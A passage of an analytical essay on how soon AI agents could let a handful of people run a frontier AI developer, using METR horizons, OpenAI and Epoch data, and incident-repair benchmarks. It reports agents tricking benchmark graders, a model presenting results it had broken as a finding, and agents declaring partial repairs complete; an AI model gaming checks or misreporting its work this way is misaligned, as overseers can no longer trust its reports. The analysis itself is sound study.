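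Together, these corrections could plausibly remove most of the contradiction between METR's chart and OpenAI's data. They do much less to change the forecast of when a small crew could run a developer. If a benchmark hour is worth only 15 minutes of an experienced engineer's time, METR's numbers are fine, but agents inside OpenAI still become unreliable on tasks that would take that engineer more than about 15 minutes. Only the correction for impossible tasks raises the estimate of what agents can do alone, since a person would have failed at those tasks too.

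The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, which would matter a great deal because only one developer has to reach the point where a handful of people can run it. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are speeding up AI progress supports this idea, as does Fable 5.1's lead in software engineering. But that lead is a modest three points, and Anthropic has not published unassisted success rates like OpenAI's. Naam calls the company's redactions from METR's report irresponsible. Anthropic would do much to settle the question by publishing the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that Claude finishes without help.

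### How long the gap would last

Even a large gap doesn't necessarily mean a long delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If internal horizons doubled every four months, the pace Kokotajlo assumed for METR's benchmark, agents would go from 12 minutes to over six hours in about 20 months, by mid-2028. The delay would last many years only if the internal horizon also grew more slowly than the benchmark one.

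Naam argues that it does. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. The fit to OpenAI's success rates gives a similar result for March to October. The horizon at 80% success grew by only about 30% in those seven months, a doubling every 19 months. The horizon at 50% grew 2.6-fold, a doubling every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. At the 80% horizon's rate, the same five doublings would take nearly eight years.

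The eight-year estimate is very uncertain. With the two-point errors considered above, the 80% horizon might have nearly doubled since March or might have shrunk, and a near-doubling would cut the wait to about three years. It is still plausible that agents have become much better at long tasks while failing at a steady share of short ones, for reasons that have little to do with length, such as vague instructions or a missing permission. A company can fix missing permissions by giving agents more authority, though this carries some risk. Vague instructions will probably persist because busy people write them.

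A good reply to all this is that staff hand agents harder tasks as the agents improve. OpenAI itself warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate and that the figures don't isolate changes in capability. In January the researchers used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August they were using them much more for technical help and for monitoring runs, and were delegating more high-level and long-running work. Two tasks that each take a person three hours can still differ greatly in how clearly they are specified. If the October tasks were less clearly specified than the March ones, agents improved faster than the success rates did.

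However, the same habit inflates the level of the success rates. Researchers give agents the jobs they think agents can handle and keep the rest, and high-level planning is still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produce. A crew of five would have to delegate almost everything, including the work that researchers now prefer to do themselves, and agents probably succeed less often at that work. So OpenAI's data may overstate how close agents are to working alone, even if it also understates how quickly they are improving.

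Spending suggests that the agents are very useful despite their failures. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, though part of the rise may come from a shift to more expensive models. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. The 40% figure seems a fair distance from the Automated Coder, at which a company would rather lose all its software engineers than its coding agents, though the comparison is loose because a research team does more than write code. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

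Naam's critique weakens the AI Futures Project's latest dates less than it weakens a forecast that simply extends METR's chart, because the group now relies mostly on other evidence. But much of that evidence is about how much AI speeds up people, and it could all be correct even if AI remains unreliable without human help.

### Watching runs and writing serving code

The number of people needed to run a frontier developer depends less on agents' average success across research tasks than on their success at particular jobs in the technical stack. OpenAI reported that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time when writing code for running and serving models.

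The split favours temporary operation, because a crew that keeps an existing model running for six weeks can leave the serving code as it is. A crew with no end date will eventually have to change it for new chips, new models or newly discovered security holes. Even the 79% means an agent fails about one time in five. If two agents watched the same run and their failures were independent, both would fail only about 4% of the time. But two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, so a second copy probably adds much less protection.

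Other evidence from OpenAI suggests that agents are better at operations than the 25% implies. The September post reports that they excel at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team stopped holding them. The day after the November post, OpenAI described its Performance Factory, a system in which agents respond to alerts about ChatGPT's speed, look for the cause, put their diagnosis through an adversarial review, and work on a fix.

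These findings are compatible because diagnosing a fault in existing software is a narrower job than writing new serving code. OpenAI's engineers say of the Performance Factory that "fixing the regression is the hard part". A small crew might therefore hand over much of the diagnosis to AI quite soon but still need people who could write or approve the harder fixes.

### An employee's standard

OpenAI's figures describe agents that it sells and grades with AI. Epoch AI ran a smaller trial that held agents to the standard it expects of its own staff. In the October round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff had written a rubric for each task listing what they would expect from a human colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch would be happy to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye,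 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

Newer models did not change the result. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others. None met the employee standard, although the two named in the title lead Epoch's own capabilities index. This also weakens the idea that Anthropic is far ahead, because its models failed along with the rest, and in October its best one only tied with OpenAI's.

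In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the empty results as an important finding about the models it was testing. This kind of failure would be worrying on a technical stack, because a system administrator who broke a setting and then blamed the hardware for the results could send a crew looking in the wrong place for days.

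But the trial is weaker evidence about timing than its headline suggests. Work passes only if it meets every item on the rubric, so a model can improve a great deal before any of its work passes. If a rubric has 20 items and an agent meets each one independently 90% of the time, it would pass in 12% of attempts. At 97% per item, it would pass in 54%. Scores of this kind can stay near zero for years and then rise within months. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and that job is now partly automated. If tasks are removed once agents master them, the finding that no model meets the standard is partly a result of how the tasks were selected.

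Much of Epoch's work also differs from running a technical stack. The models did worst at open-ended jobs that depend on taste and judgement, such as designing a clear chart from examples of the house style, and better at coding and data analysis. A crew that only keeps a model running doesn't need to design good charts, but it does need judgement in security work, which often lacks a clear specification. The trial is therefore a warning mainly about security.

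### Forecasts for the middle of the century

The latest dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about a very broad milestone. To meet it, a commercially available AI system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

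Experts and superforecasters both give an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the same condition, the experts give a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, so their overall chance by that year is only about 20%.

Running a technical stack is in most respects an easier target than the panel's milestone. It takes a few kinds of engineer and administrator, while the milestone also requires AI to beat very good lawyers, teachers and novelists at their non-physical work. A developer could use a model that it hasn't released, and an insider who wanted power would hardly be deterred by paying five times the cost of labour. Neither would have to wait for a panel to agree. Agents could therefore be good enough for a small crew to run a developer many years before 2047, even if the panel is right.

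In one respect, the milestone is easier to reach than running a frontier developer with a handful of people. AI can meet it even if it fails to beat people on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and although it must outperform professionals on the rest, its serious mistakes need not be rare. If that tenth includes recovering from a failed security update, AI could meet the panel's milestone while a company still needed a full on-call rota.

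The panel's short-term record is a reason to discount its dates. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast for the longest 80% horizon on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and by 8 May METR had measured the Mythos preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts didn't expect a horizon of eight hours until 2030. They seem to have underestimated how fast benchmark results would rise. Their expectations about actual jobs may hold up better, since a forecaster who thinks, as Naam does, that benchmarks run far ahead of real work could underestimate benchmark results and still be right about jobs.

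## What task-horizon trends say about work that must rarely fail

Both sides of the argument about small crews use time horizons, but METR reports them only at 50% and 80% success. A crew of five could not let an agent replace secret keys or restore a failed service if the agent failed one time in five. It would want to know when agents will succeed at least 99% of the time on a job that fills an engineer's eight-hour shift. Forecasters can estimate that date only by extending METR's curve well beyond the data, and the answer depends a lot on the shape of the curve.

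### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no successful human attempt, an expert usually estimates the length.

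An agent then gets the same instructions and tools and makes six independent attempts at each task, according to METR, although METR (2026) gave eight as the typical number in a March analysis. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers recheck suspicious passes, because agents sometimes trick the marking program instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length:

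p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon is h, since p is one half when t equals h. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, the bracketed term equals one quarter, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller β widens the gap.

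A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work without intervention. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The tasks come almost entirely from coding, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the trend measures progress at coding and research and only indirectly at operations. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on reading a screen, which would hinder an agent that has to use a supplier's web dashboard. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, a rough stand-in for the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed.

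METR's tasks resemble a newcomer's work because METR designed them to be self-contained, with instructions that include everything the person or agent needs. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves out what engineers learn from maintaining one system for years. An agent that can search the company's old incident reports might pick up some of that knowledge, but METR's suite doesn't test this. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when scoring covers the quality of the whole result.

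### From seven months to 3.6

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The estimated pace depends on the start date. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

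*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November and uses tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week. That doubling time is slower than the 89 days from January. The suites differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the trend was still speeding up in 2026.

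Even without further acceleration, the trend has been faster than some careful forecasts predicted. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a January prediction that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. If a work week means 40 hours, the November figure is at the top of Cotra's range.

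The horizon estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *How to game the METR plot* criticised the original suite for having only 14 tasks of one to four hours. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on just five of them. A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. METR's March analysis found that leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of optimisation problems. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of them. By spring the best agents had essentially saturated the suite, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), so METR needed longer tasks.

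*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recomputed the trend with uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the current pace that would shift a forecast by only about four months. The check could not cover one bias that might matter more. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, it has underestimated how long those tasks take, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

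METR also tested judgement in its November update, and models did badly. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

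The split probably exists because developers train agents by rewarding success, which works best when a program can confirm it. A program can check much of operations work, such as whether a restarted job is running. Judgement calls in security are often harder to check, because people may not learn the right answer for weeks. The horizon trend is therefore probably a better guide to when agents can keep training runs and servers going than to when they can administer security.

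### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

To establish 99% reliability, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, according to its January note. Its whole suite has 228. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 tasks in a row about 5% of the time, so even a perfect score on a smaller set would not be enough. The tasks must be varied because agents in real use often fail on unusual cases that nobody thought to include.

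Faulty tasks would also distort the results more at this level of reliability. If 2% of the tasks had a misleading instruction or a bug in the marking program, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The tasks would also have to be very short, because agents reach such high success rates only on short tasks. METR says very short tasks are harder to design and harder to time people on reliably.

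METR nevertheless expects the true 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because the trends for those two are so similar. In the original paper, they doubled every 212 and 213 days. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems because both horizons come from a single curve with two adjustable numbers, so they are not independent measurements, as METR concedes. The estimates below still use METR's assumption because no better one seems to be available.

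### Extending the curve to 99%

An agent that roughly matched the best results of early 2026 would have a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. METR's 12-hour figure is for Opus 4.6. The 1.5-hour figure was the best 80% horizon by late April, but it may belong to another model, since METR's March analysis implies that Opus 4.6 managed only a little over an hour.

The 80% horizon is one eighth of the 50% horizon. Since one eighth is one quarter to the power 1.5, the exponent 1/β in the formula is 1.5. At 99% success the bracket becomes 1/99, and 99 to the power 1.5 is about 985, so the 99% horizon is 12 hours divided by 985, or 44 seconds. With an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, it would be about 20 seconds. So an agent that completes half of 12-hour tasks reaches 99% success only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. Its 99% horizon would have to double 9.4 times to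 reach eight hours, which would take 34 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with a much more hopeful result. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. A long task is then a chain of small steps in which one failure ruins the whole, so the chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. An agent that completes half of the 12-hour tasks completes a quarter of the 24-hour ones. The 99% horizon is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about a seventieth of it. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes, which is only 5.5 doublings, or 20 months, short of an eight-hour shift.

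The same calculation works for newer models, with some guesswork. The rows for the Mythos preview start from METR's estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success. For GPT-6 Astra, the table counts a work week as 40 hours and assumes that the figure is for 50% success. The logistic rows for both models assume the same steepness as in the first example. The dates count from the month METR published each result.

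| Starting point | Curve | 99% horizon | Doublings to 8 hours | Date at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | logistic | 44 seconds | 9.4 | late 2028 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | constant failure rate | 10 minutes | 5.5 | late 2027 |
| Mythos preview, May 2026 | logistic | 1.5 minutes | 8.3 | late 2028 |
| Mythos preview, May 2026 | constant failure rate | 8 minutes | 5.8 | early 2028 |
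| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | logistic | 2.4 minutes | 7.6 | early 2029 |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | constant failure rate | 35 minutes | 3.8 | early 2028 |

Using the newer models hardly changes the dates, which mostly confirms that horizons kept growing on trend during 2026. The choice of curve shifts the dates by about a year. Separately, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 allows for dates up to four months later or nine months earlier.

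The logistic curve appears to fit better. Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. That was nearly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, whose 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes. It is well off for the agents of early 2026, for which the model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours and the measured figure is 1.5 hours. Ord anticipated that this could happen if some tasks are harder per minute than others, because averaging over them produces a curve with a longer tail than any single task would have.

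Part of the mismatch is probably measurement error, though. METR's human completion times are noisy, and its March analysis suggests that this noise makes the best models' 50% horizons too long and their 80% horizons too short. A rough correction lowers the 50% horizon by about 30% and raises the 80% horizon by about 20%. In the example, they become 8.4 and 1.8 hours. The 99% horizon then rises from 44 seconds to three minutes on the logistic curve and falls to seven minutes on Ord's, which shrinks the gap between them from a factor of 14 to 2.4. The wait on the logistic curve drops to about 26 months. The correction is very uncertain, but it makes 44 seconds look too pessimistic.

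Data near 50% cannot settle which curve is right, because two curves can be close there and still differ widely at 99%. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to models' results on mathematics problems and got similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient shape, not one derived from a theory of how an agent's reasoning breaks down.

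Neither of them handles the failures that should worry a small crew most, which are occasional failures at tasks that ought to be trivial. These failures also distort METR's fit. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had strictly improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The trivial failures shouldn't be dismissed as noise in favor of the cleaner curve, because they determine whether an agent can meet a 99% standard. An agent that fails one easy task in 50 for no clear reason has no 99% horizon at any length, even if its 50% horizon keeps growing.

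People fail at trivial tasks too, perhaps once in 100 or 200 attempts, according to research that METR cites. Ord notes that the human experts on METR's suite succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. A 99% success rate on an eight-hour task is therefore far above what those experts managed alone. An on-call engineer gets closer to that rate by knowing the system and waking a colleague when stuck.

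Several adjustments would push the dates later. If a newcomer needs four times as long as an engineer who knows the system, an eight-hour shift is a 32-hour task on METR's scale, which adds two doublings, or seven months. Starting from the internal company horizons that Naam compares with METR's would add about 18 months, including the newcomer effect, even if those horizons grew as fast as METR's. Raising the required reliability from 99% to 99.9% adds another 12 months in Ord's model and 18 on the logistic curve.

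### An uneven scale

All these estimates assume that each doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, using item-response theory, a set of statistical methods for estimating test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. They then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans.

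Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian's curves beat the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures of how well it predicted held-out results. Most of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lay between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two versions give nearly the same curves, so the 50% horizons barely change.

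This matters more for the 99% horizon, because most of the estimates in the table lie inside the flat stretch or just below it. Going from two minutes to 30 takes almost four doublings, or 14 months at the current pace, but agents might do it much faster. The time saved would be less than 14 months, because a curve with a flat stretch has to be steeper elsewhere than the straight line through the same data. Still, this is a reason to think the logistic dates are somewhat too late.

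Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why tasks longer than METR's old limit of about 30 hours should continue the pattern. Beyond that limit, difficulty could flatten out again or climb steeply. The newest horizons exceed it, so reaching a 40-hour horizon may not represent the same kind of progress as going from five hours to 12.

### Retries and checkers

The calculation assumes that an agent gets one attempt and that nobody checks its work. A real crew would do better, though probably by less than if attempts were independent. If an agent succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, seven attempts bring the chance of at least one success above 99%. In METR's results, attempts at the same task are far from independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds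 half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to 58%, and further attempts cannot raise it above 67%.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same thing across all the models. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all passes or all fails, but 83% were. Retrying also requires that the crew can see the failure and undo it. An agent can restart a failed training job, for example, but can't recover a key after deleting the only copy.

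When an agent fails consistently at the same kinds of task, a crew can learn which ones they are. Suppose an agent has restored crashed servers 500 times without a mistake but regularly gets certificate renewals wrong. The crew can hand over the first job and keep the second. The agent's average success rate over all tasks of that length is a poor guide to either. For routine work that repeats every day, a small crew could therefore become practical well before the 99% horizon reaches eight hours. The horizon is more relevant to faults nobody has seen before.

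A second agent that checks the work can also lower the success rate the first one needs. If the checker catches four in five failures and raises no false alarms, and the first agent succeeds on 95% of tasks, only 1% of tasks end in an undetected failure. Requiring 95% instead of 99% brings the date forward by about 13 months on the logistic curve and eight in Ord's model. Four in five is a generous assumption if the checker is a copy of the same model, and someone has to fix the failures it catches. METR warned in its January note that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human work.

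### One long task or many short ones

The hardest part of applying task horizons to operations is deciding what counts as a task. METR defines a task as a coherent piece of work that is hard to split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of a night shift is also a series of separate tasks, because one alert usually has nothing to do with the next.

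Suppose the 12-hour agent from the first example works a shift of 48 separate alerts, each of which would take a person ten minutes. On the logistic curve, it would complete a single eight-hour task about 57% of the time. It would handle each ten-minute alert correctly about 95% of the time, but its chance of getting all 48 right is only 7%. In Ord's model, the chance of success is 63% in both cases, because only total human time matters. So on the logistic curve, a series of short jobs is far riskier than one long job of the same total length. That is odd if a long job is itself made of short steps, but it would make sense if agents notice and repair some of their own mistakes during a long task.

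A mishandled alert also seldom ruins the whole shift, because the agent may get another chance at it or the problem may be harmless until morning. Requiring no mistakes is too strict for most of the 48 alerts, but reasonable for the few that involve keys or deleted data.

Some operational work is one long task. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, and handling a bad outage is much like that. But some mistakes build up slowly across shifts. An agent might loosen a permission each night to let a job finish, and each decision could look fine on its own. A benchmark of self-contained tasks would not detect this buildup, however long the tasks were.

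A crew that ran the servers round the clock for six weeks would cover 126 eight-hour shifts. If agents succeeded at 99% of them, the crew should still expect one or two failures in that time, and about 22 over two years.

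## How many people the remaining failures would need

Whether a crew can tolerate one or two failed shifts in six weeks depends on how long its systems can be down. Engineers express this limit as an availability target, the share of time a service must work. The yearly figures below come from Google's *Availability Table*, which assumes no planned downtime. The six-week figures apply the same percentages to the period of temporary operation.

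| Availability target | Downtime allowed in a year | Downtime allowed in six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.65 days | about 10 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | about 1 hour |
| 99.99% | 52.6 minutes | about 6 minutes |

OpenAI's four-hour outage in December 2024 would use up less than a twentieth of the downtime allowed in a year at 99% availability, almost half at 99.9%, and more than four years' worth at 99.99%. Paying customers expect better than 99%, but a crew that runs the model only for itself could probably accept it, since ten hours without a model in six weeks is mostly a nuisance.

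A stricter uptime target doesn't necessarily require more people, because at some point people become too slow to help. A service with a 99.99% target can be down for 13 minutes a quarter. Google's *Being On-Call* gives five minutes as a typical response time for services that users depend on, which would leave the engineer eight minutes to find the fault and fix it. A company with that target has to let software or agents act before anyone has looked at the problem, whereas a 99% target leaves time for people to approve each risky repair.

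Downtime is also a crude measure for a service that runs in many places at once. Google's *Embracing Risk* says that time-based availability is usually unhelpful to the company for this reason, and recommends measuring the share of requests that fail instead. Losing one of ten serving sites doesn't raise that share if the other nine have room for its traffic. A crew with few users and many machines could therefore wait until morning to fix many faults.

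### What breaks in large training runs

Only three of the 419 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run (0.7%) took much manual work. That is one every 18 days, and Meta achieved it without today's agents. But the count excludes faults that didn't stop the run, and people may have spent a few minutes on many of the other interruptions.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger sample of about 55,000 incidents in three months across 778,135 training jobs, or roughly 600 a day. About 72% were failures with a clear sign of what had gone wrong, such as an error message from a chip or a full disk. In another 11%, the job froze, slowed down or began to produce meaningless numbers without a clear sign of the cause. The remaining 17% were engineers stopping a job to change its code or data, rather than failures.

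ByteDance's software handles most failures crudely. It removes a suspect machine, puts in a spare and restarts from a recent checkpoint. If it can't tell which machine is at fault, it may remove a group of eight, though usually only one or two are faulty. When restarting doesn't help, the software goes back to an earlier version of the training code, and engineers look for the bug while the run continues. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 chips each, removing machines after routine checks resolved 33% of failures, retrying resolved 23%, and going back to older code resolved 9%. Only 1.2% needed the most elaborate procedure, which replays the job on different groups of machines to find the faulty one.

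These methods save labour by wasting some hardware, which suits a crew with plenty of chips and few people, although someone still has to repair the machines eventually. They also move much of the human work from the middle of the night to office hours. Using these methods, a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. Training can tolerate far more interruption than serving can, since a service with 97% availability would be down for 11 days a year.

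The hard cases took much longer. ByteDance's engineers needed over an hour and a half to diagnose one frozen job by hand, and more than eight hours of stress tests to find chips that were returning wrong numbers. In another case, the training job restarted on spare machines long before the engineers found the cause, which took several days of background testing. Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of the faults that silently corrupt data.

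Changes to the software cause many of the failures. In one month of ByteDance's larger jobs, 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses, a common kind of crash, came from the engineers' own code. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which bugs in code and configuration accounted for 39.5% of serious incidents. A six-week crew could freeze the software, which would prevent new bugs of this kind.

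### From incidents to people

A simple model estimates crew size from incident counts and the escalation rate, which is the share of incidents that agents cannot resolve and must pass to a person.

weekly human hours = incidents per week × escalation rate × hours per case ÷ share of staff time available for cases

Suppose a developer has 1,000 incidents a day, each escalated case takes a person two hours, and staff can spend half their time on cases. At an escalation rate of 10%, staff get 700 cases a week, which take 1,400 hours. Each person on a 40-hour week has 20 hours for cases, so the developer needs 70 people.

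| Escalation rate | Cases a day | People needed at 2 hours a case | People needed at 6 hours a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 70 | 210 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

A thousand incidents a day is plausible for a large developer. ByteDance's 600 covers only training, and serving and security produce incidents too. At Meta's failure rate per chip, a million chips would produce nearly 500 interruptions a day. But a thousand is far too high for a crew that runs one model for itself. Meta's run had about eight interruptions a day, and even if 10% of them were escalated, handling them would take only about half of one person's working week.

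The half share matches Google's rule that its site reliability engineers spend at most 50% of their time on operational work and the rest on engineering that should reduce future incidents. A crew that had to last only six weeks could skip that engineering work. At an escalation rate of 1%, three people could then do the work of seven if they worked 60 hours a week and spent all of that time on cases.

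The hours per case are harder to estimate. At Google, an incident serious enough to alert an engineer takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, making the repair, writing a review and fixing the underlying bugs. Agents could do much of the writing and some of the fixing, so two hours may be a fair estimate for an ordinary case. But as agents improve, the cases they pass on will increasingly be those that take people longest. If the single daily case at a 0.1% escalation rate took eight hours, the crew would need nearly three people, four times as many as at two hours. Cutting the escalation rate tenfold would therefore probably cut the crew by less than tenfold.

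### Estimating the escalation rate

Nobody seems to have published an escalation rate for a frontier developer. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks in which agents repair faults that researchers put into working systems.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest studies, ran real business software under steady traffic, introduced faults and gave each agent an hour to repair them. A repair passed only if the service recovered, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, and the agent had not damaged or changed anything it shouldn't have. The best setup, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time on 20 tasks. The tests predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

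*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the spring on 90 problems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, diagnosed and repaired 60.7% of them. Counting repairs alone, the best agent fixed 78.5%. That rate may be more relevant to staffing, because agents often restored service after a wrong diagnosis. On a test of diagnosis alone, the best model scored 47% in May (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A year earlier, *ITBench* (Jha, 2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4% of reliability problems. The tests differ too much to show a trend, but agents have clearly become much better at this work.

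Fu and colleagues designed the benchmark's tasks to expose weaknesses in the best models. Most everyday incidents are much easier, and ordinary software often settles them before an agent gets involved. Applying the agents' 36% failure rate on the benchmark to all incidents would therefore overstate the staff needed, at about 250 people for a developer with 1,000 incidents a day. Multiplying that rate by the share of incidents that are as hard as the benchmark's would give a better estimate.

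Meta's data suggests a low value for that share. If only the 0.7% of interruptions that took much manual work are that hard, and agents fail at 36% of them, the escalation rate is about 0.25%. At two hours a case, 1,000 incidents a day would then need about two people. ByteDance's data suggests a high value. If every failure without a clear sign of its cause is that hard, the share is 13%, excluding planned restarts. The escalation rate is then nearly 5%, and the crew needs about 33 people. The high estimate is probably too pessimistic for training, because ByteDance's software resolved many of these failures without help. It may be closer for serving and security, where removing a machine and restarting fixes the problem less often.

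Even 5% would include only the failures that agents report. Among attempts at problems with several faults, Fu and colleagues found 595 in which the agent had made only part of the necessary repair, and in 549 of those it declared the work complete. If agents in a real company got ten repairs a day wrong and were equally unaware of it, people would hear about fewer than one a day. A low escalation rate can mean either that agents are skilled or that they don't notice their mistakes, so a company that cut its staff based on that rate alone could be making a serious error.

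Independent checks would catch many of these mistakes. Fu and colleagues judged every repair with ordinary software that monitored the service under load, and a developer could do the same before closing an incident. This might also raise the success rate without a better model. In 55% of attempts, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, yet 41% of those attempts failed. In about half of these failures, the agent had stopped before the service recovered, sometimes with a backlog still to clear. An automatic check could prompt it to continue. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept changing settings it had already fixed. Giving the models more time to reason raised the pass rate only from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

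Passing a case to a person doesn't guarantee a repair. Fu and colleagues cite a separate test on databases in which human administrators failed to safely repair about one problem in 15. They safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

### The on-call floor

At an escalation rate of 0.1%, the staffing model's estimate is less than one person, but one person cannot be on call every hour of the year. Once the escalation rate is low enough, the crew size is the number of people needed to keep someone on call at all times.

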